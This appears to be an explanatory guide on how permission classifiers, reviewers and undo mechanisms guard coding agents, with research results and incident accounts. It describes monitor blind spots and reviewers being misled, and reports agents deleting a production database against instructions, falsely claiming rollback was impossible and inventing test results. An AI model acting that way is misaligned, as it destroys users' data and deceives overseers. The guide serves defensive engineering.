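The classifier still doesn't receive the output of commands. According to the November documentation, Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's commands and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, but removes tool results. This applies only to requests that Claude Code sends itself. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review, and the `/status` command shows whether they do.

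Anthropic removes tool output from the classifier's input because a web page or file might contain instructions meant to mislead the classifier. In its tests, including tool output and the agent's messages also made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. But without this information, the classifier can't determine where an action's target came from. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier can't distinguish a job number found through a search from one the agent made up.

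The classifier also can't detect which host ran a command, because it receives only the command and not the output. If the agent runs `ssh db-prod hostname` and an outdated alias connects it to db-stage, the output is `db-stage`, but the command the classifier receives contains the right server name. For the same reason, the classifier can't detect that a login has closed and the next command has run on the laptop.

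A check inside the command, like the one in `add-job.sh`, works regardless of what the approver can read. Claude Code also lets a user pass facts to the classifier through a hook that runs after each command. The hook can fill in a field called `classifierContext`, which the classifier treats as information from the application. For example, it could look for the host name in the output and report either "db-prod" or "some other host". Passing on only those fixed phrases keeps hostile text in the output from reaching the classifier through the hook.

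Codex takes the opposite approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the relevant commands and their output. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. The reviewer could notice `db-stage` in the output of `hostname`, but no published test measures how often it would. Reading the output also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text it contains.

Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user.

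The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test set. This result can't be compared directly with auto mode's, which came from 52 real overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect such a system to ever offer guarantees.

### Judging a command by its effects

Even an approver that reads all the earlier output has to predict what the next command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and compiles a program again. `make clean` does whatever the project's Makefile defines as cleaning. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only `build/`, but in the other the same command deletes the source code and the Git history.

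Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and holds back the output. It records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and reduces them to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets read. A second model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

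Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 682 shell tasks in SABER, a benchmark of legitimate development tasks that can easily go wrong. In some, a file contains malicious instructions. In others, the agent is likely to make a mistake, or the request is dangerous in that particular project. A second test used 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool destroys a file. Each is paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command, so an approver that blocks the harmless version has made an error.

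| Approval | Harm in SABER | Safely completed in SABER | Harm in the hidden-damage test | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which share a harness. The agent in every row was GLM-5.3-Flash. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna as the approving model, so the auto mode result doesn't show how well Anthropic's own classifier would have done. Each system attempted each task only once.

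In the hidden-damage test, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without Caper's report and 1.0% with it. Knowing the effects made the approver more accurate, not just stricter. In one task, `make migrate` also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it, but Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script. In SABER, however, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper than with no approval.

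Caper helps little with the backup job because it can restore only the container. With the network off, `ssh db-prod "..."` fails, and the report shows the attempted connection but not what would have happened on the server. With the network on, the command changes db-prod before the approver decides, and restoring the container doesn't reverse the change. Judging such a command by its effects would require a disposable copy of db-prod to run it on. Without one, the best substitute is a dry run on the real server, such as the `plan` step of `add-job.sh`.

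### A rule for choosing

An earlier section compared the burden of interrupting the user, *c*, with the expected harm of a wrong guess, *pL*. An approver catches only a fraction *d* of wrong actions, so asking for confirmation is worthwhile when *pdL* > *c*. Reversibility and reach determine most of *L*, and certainty about the target determines much of *p*. For Anthropic's testers, *d* fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, so the same prompt prevented less than a third as much harm at the end as at the start. Removing needless prompts helps each remaining prompt prevent more harm.

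The following rule puts this into practice. The first line that fits an action decides it.

1. If the target is uncertain, the agent looks it up with read-only commands or asks the user, and nobody approves anything yet.
2. If the action can't be undone, or it changes something that production or other people depend on, a person approves it.
3. If the action can be undone but reaches beyond the project, an automatic approver decides.
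4. If the action can be undone and stays inside the project, it runs without approval.

The agent's uncertainty is the first thing to consider, because approving an action doesn't supply a fact the agent is missing. A user who sees a plausible host name in an approval prompt may assume the agent had a reason for choosing it.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What it reaches | What makes the target certain | Who approves |
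|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Nothing changes | Project | The path | Nobody |
| Edit a file saved in Git | Yes | Project | The path | Nobody |
| Run the tests in a sandbox | Yes, if the project is saved in Git | Project | The sandbox | Nobody |
| Install a package listed in the project's lock file | Yes | Project and a package site | The lock file | Automatic approver |
| Push a new branch to the usual repository | Mostly; others may have copied it | Shared repository | The repository's configured address | Automatic approver |
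| Delete files that Git doesn't track | No | Project | A list of the exact files | A person |
| Read a log on db-prod | Nothing changes | Production | The host name in the output | Automatic approver |
| Restart a service on db-stage | Yes, after a short interruption | Test server | A host check in the same call | Automatic approver, or a person if colleagues are using the server |
| Add the backup job on db-prod | Yes, until it first runs | Production | The check in `add-job.sh` | A person |
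| Change the structure of the production database | Often only from a backup | Production | The database's own reply to an identity query | A person, after a tested backup |

The table omits deleting the production database because the agent's credential shouldn't allow it. An approval prompt is a poor substitute for that restriction, since someone could approve the deletion by clicking without paying attention.

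The default modes come close to this rule but need some adjustment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In Claude Code, an `ask` rule makes auto mode stop for a person:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(ssh *)"]
  }
}
```

An approval rule for `ssh db-prod *` would miss `ssh -S none db-prod`, because Claude Code compares the rule with the command as written. A rule for all `ssh` commands would catch it, but would also require approval before the agent reads a log over `ssh`, and wouldn't cover a script that calls `ssh`. If the prompts become too frequent, a separate read-only account for logs is safer than allowing every `ssh` command.

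In Codex, `ssh` needs network access, which is off by default, so Codex already asks before running it. The user should avoid adding a rule that always allows commands beginning with `ssh`. With Auto-review on, a reviewer answers these requests in the user's place. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests if its policy permits, needs evidence of the user's authorization for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. A user who wants to approve changes to db-prod personally should leave Auto-review off for that session.

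### A good and a bad approval prompt

A typical prompt for the backup job might look like this:

```
The agent wants to run a command:
  ssh db-prod 'sudo -n -u backup sh -s apply' < add-job.sh
Reason: set up the nightly backup

[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again for ssh]  [No]
```

The reason repeats the user's request, and the command doesn't show what the script will change. If the alias pointed to db-stage, this prompt would look the same, so even a careful reader couldn't catch the mistake. The second button would also approve every later login to any server.

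A better prompt shows what the server reported and what will be different afterwards:

```
Add 1 scheduled job on a PRODUCTION server

Server replied:  db-prod, account backup, America/New_York
New line:        0 2 * * * /usr/local/bin/backup-db
Meaning:         every day at 02:00 New York time, until removed
Existing jobs:   4, all kept
To undo:         remove this line; the old table is in ./before

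[Add this job once]  [Show the script]  [Cancel]
```

The server's reply and the job count should come from a program that has just contacted db-prod, not from the model, which may repeat its own mistake in a summary. The word PRODUCTION has to come from a list that a person maintains. The prompt states that the job will keep running, because the user is approving every future run as well as the change to the table.

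Most harnesses don't let users redesign their approval prompts, but the `plan` step of `add-job.sh` provides the most important information. The user can tell the agent to stop after `plan`, check that the host, account, time zone and new line are correct, and only then let it run `apply`.

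## Undoing a mistake and finding what it touched

Some mistakes will get past every check, so anyone who runs an agent also needs a way to reverse its changes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed harm and had a known outcome, the damage was easy to reverse in 31%, took considerable effort to reverse in 29%, and was at least partly permanent in 40%. People rarely post about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

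### What can be undone

| What changed | Means of recovery | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a project | Version control, such as Git | Uncommitted work, ignored files and everything outside the repository |
| A whole disk | Snapshots | Changes made since the last snapshot |
| A database | Point-in-time recovery | Anything older than the retention period |
| A deleted cloud resource | Delayed deletion, or stored earlier versions | Anything whose waiting period has ended |

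Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete along with the files. A copy on a remote server protects the history only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to overwrite that copy.

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. Restoring it undoes every change made since, including those made by other people and programs, so snapshots suit a disposable virtual machine better than a busy server.

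Point-in-time recovery restores a database by loading a full copy and replaying a log of every later change up to the second before the mistake. Replit, a service for building and hosting apps with an AI agent, keeps seven days of this history by default. After a restore, its users can go further back but not forward again, so choosing too early a time loses good data unless they export the damaged database first. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, recommends taking a snapshot at the start of each agent session and before any change to a database's structure.

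Delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, gives people time to notice a mistake. The delay doesn't help if the agent can use its credential to end it early.

None of these methods can take back a message. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents that saves the old state before every destructive action. It acknowledges that this doesn't work for sent emails and published posts, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. A leaked secret can't be made private again, although its owner can revoke it and issue a new one. Restoring a server also doesn't undo what a scheduled job on it has already done to other systems.

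Backups help only if the agent can't delete them. PocketOS lost its visible backups along with its database because one request deleted both. In the backup example, an agent with root access to db-prod can delete every backup file there and use any storage password in the script. It's safer to have a separate backup server log in to db-prod and fetch the files, so that db-prod holds no credential for the backup server. The backup server must keep old files even after they disappear from db-prod, or it will copy the deletion.

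### Holding changes back until someone reviews them

Staging here means keeping changes apart from the real data until someone accepts them, and is unrelated to a staging server. Database transactions work this way on a small scale. Until someone runs `COMMIT`, `ROLLBACK` discards every change made since `BEGIN`.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that does the same for an agent's files. The agent's commands use it as they would the ordinary disk. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent and leaves the original in place. It records each change in a journal. At the end the user reviews the net changes and either commits or discards them, and the agent can do neither.

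YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try something else. The journal keeps the abandoned changes so the user can still review them. YoloFS can also block a read until the user allows it, because nothing can undo reading a secret.

In each of 11 test tasks, a routine command, such as a code check, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 let the damage through in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For instance, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treated this as normal. The user could still have rejected those changes before committing them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than it would be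 in a large project.

Wu and colleagues also ran YoloFS, with a different agent model, on the 102 hidden-damage tasks they used to test Caper. The agent reverted changes in 66 runs. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of runs ended in harm, compared with 6.9% in the same harness when Caper judged each command's effects before accepting them. The agent safely completed 22.5% of tasks with YoloFS and 40.2% with Caper.

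Part of the difference probably arises because YoloFS had the agent that chose a command also judge its effects, whereas Caper used a second model, which may simply be a better judge. The harm figure also seems to leave out the user's final review, YoloFS's last safeguard. Even so, agents that are shown their own damage miss enough of it that someone else should review the changes.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies a similar idea to databases and external services. Its system, EffectMatch, compares the changes an agent made with the approved ones and stops later steps if they differ. It caught every mismatch in 39 combinations of task and fault, and accepted every clean run. For these tests, the researchers specified the approved outcomes in advance. That would be easy for the backup job, since the only approved change is one new line in one table.

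### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin's post is the most direct evidence, and it suggests that the ordinary rollback function was enough.

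Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie but notes that the agent had no access to that documentation, so it may have had no information about the feature. Either way, the user could have found the right answer by reading the documentation or trying the rollback.

Replit has since separated development databases from production ones. A checkpoint rollback now restores the code and the development database but not the production database, so anyone who follows the 2025 accounts today would restore the wrong one. Restoring the production database requires point-in-time recovery or a daily backup.

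### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is a first-hand account by alexeyondata, the owner of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. It describes how DataTalks.Club lost its course platform. The owner was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which the owner had left on an old computer.

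Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the live platform and began creating a second set of resources. The owner noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, the owner copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer.

The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and the owner didn't notice. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the production system. Running it deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated snapshots.

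While the file was missing, Terraform had no record of the live resources. Once the file was restored, `terraform destroy` would delete them. Someone could have caught the second error by reading the output of `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what the command would delete.

The owner paid for faster support, and Amazon found a snapshot that wasn't visible in the owner's account. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The owner was lucky, and couldn't have planned on this copy because they had no way of knowing it existed.

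Afterwards, the owner created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform. A nightly job now restores the latest backup into a new database and counts the rows in one table. This proves that the backup loads, but not that it came from the right database.

### The television edit, October 2026

An AI agent probably had nothing to do with the loss of the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had deleted it. In Gil's (2026) account of the report, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server. International coverage followed, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks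 before release*.

The broadcaster, TV4, initially confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it didn't know about the AI claim (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). It then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's programme director also said a backup had failed. TV4's explanation is more credible than the original report because it has a named source and an investigation behind it.

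The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from November to 2027.

### Logs the agent can't edit

An agent's own account is a useful starting point, but it isn't enough to establish what happened. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

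The server keeps better records. On Debian and Ubuntu, the SSH server logs which key each login used, `sudo` logs the commands it runs, `crontab` logs when someone replaces a table, and cron logs every run. But these records have gaps. If an agent sends a script to `sudo sh -s`, the log shows `sh -s` but not the script, so the harness's session log is worth keeping too.

An agent with root access can edit the logs on its own server. The usual remedy is to send each line to another machine as soon as it appears. On a server that uses the logging program rsyslog, this setting does so:

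```
auth,authpriv,cron.*  @@loghost
```

The agent must have no credential for `loghost`. Without one, it could still stop the forwarding, but it couldn't remove the lines already sent. This simple form of forwarding is unencrypted, so it should only be used on a trusted internal network.

Cloud providers keep similar records. In the DataTalks.Club case, Amazon's event list still showed that night's backup after the snapshot was no longer visible, so the owner could ask support about that specific backup.

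### Cleaning up the misplaced backup job

Suppose an outdated alias sent the agent to db-stage, and the job has run there for three nights from the `backup` account's crontab. Suppose also that the script uploads each backup to storage that both servers share, keeps only the seven newest files there and emails the team. Each run may then have had several effects:

| Effect | Where to look | Can someone undo it? |
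|---|---|---|
| A new file on db-stage | Files that the `backup` account wrote around 02:00 | Yes |
| A new file in shared storage | The storage service's access log | Yes |
| An older production backup deleted to make room | The same log | Only if the service keeps earlier versions |
| An email reporting a successful backup | The mail server's log | No, but a correction can follow |
| No backup of db-prod that night | The list of production backups | Only if point-in-time recovery was already on |

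The order of the steps below is based on engineering judgment. The first step deals with the job, which will otherwise run again at 02:00. Saving the evidence comes before any cleanup because cleanup destroys it. A person should make these changes, since the agent may still be working from the same wrong assumption about the host.

1. **Disable the job.** End the agent's session, log in to db-stage and confirm the name with `hostname`. Then open the table with `sudo crontab -u backup -e` and put `#` in front of the line, which stops future runs but keeps the text. Use `pgrep -af backup-db` to see whether a run is still in progress.

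2. **Keep a copy and the logs.** Save the agent's session log, the backup script and the output of these commands somewhere the agent can't write:

   ```
   ssh db-stage 'hostname; sudo crontab -u backup -l' > stray-crontab
   ssh db-stage 'sudo journalctl -o short-iso --since "7 days ago" \
     -t sshd -t sshd-session -t sudo -t crontab -t CRON' > stray-log
   ```

3. **Revoke the credential.** Remove the agent's key from both servers and close its open connections, because SSH checks a key only at login. If the agent was using the user's own key, the user needs to set up a new one first.

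4. **List what each run changed.** Go through the effects in the table for each of the three nights. The cron log gives the time of each run, and the script shows what it was supposed to do. If the storage service can recover deleted production backups, do that now, before its retention period ends.

5. **Search the other hosts and accounts.** Repeat the earlier search for stray copies of the job on all three machines, including the places outside cron. Search db-prod's login records for the same key too, in case the agent did something else there.

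6. **Install the job correctly.** Fix the alias, then run `add-job.sh` on db-prod, first with `plan` and then with `apply`. Make one backup at the next quiet moment instead of waiting for 02:00, because production has already gone three nights without one.

7. **Verify it.** Repeat the read-back and the test restore described earlier, and check the first scheduled run.

8. **Fix the permission that allowed the error.** Here, one key worked on both servers, so the agent's next key should work only on db-prod. Once the list from step 4 is complete, delete the disabled line and the stray files.
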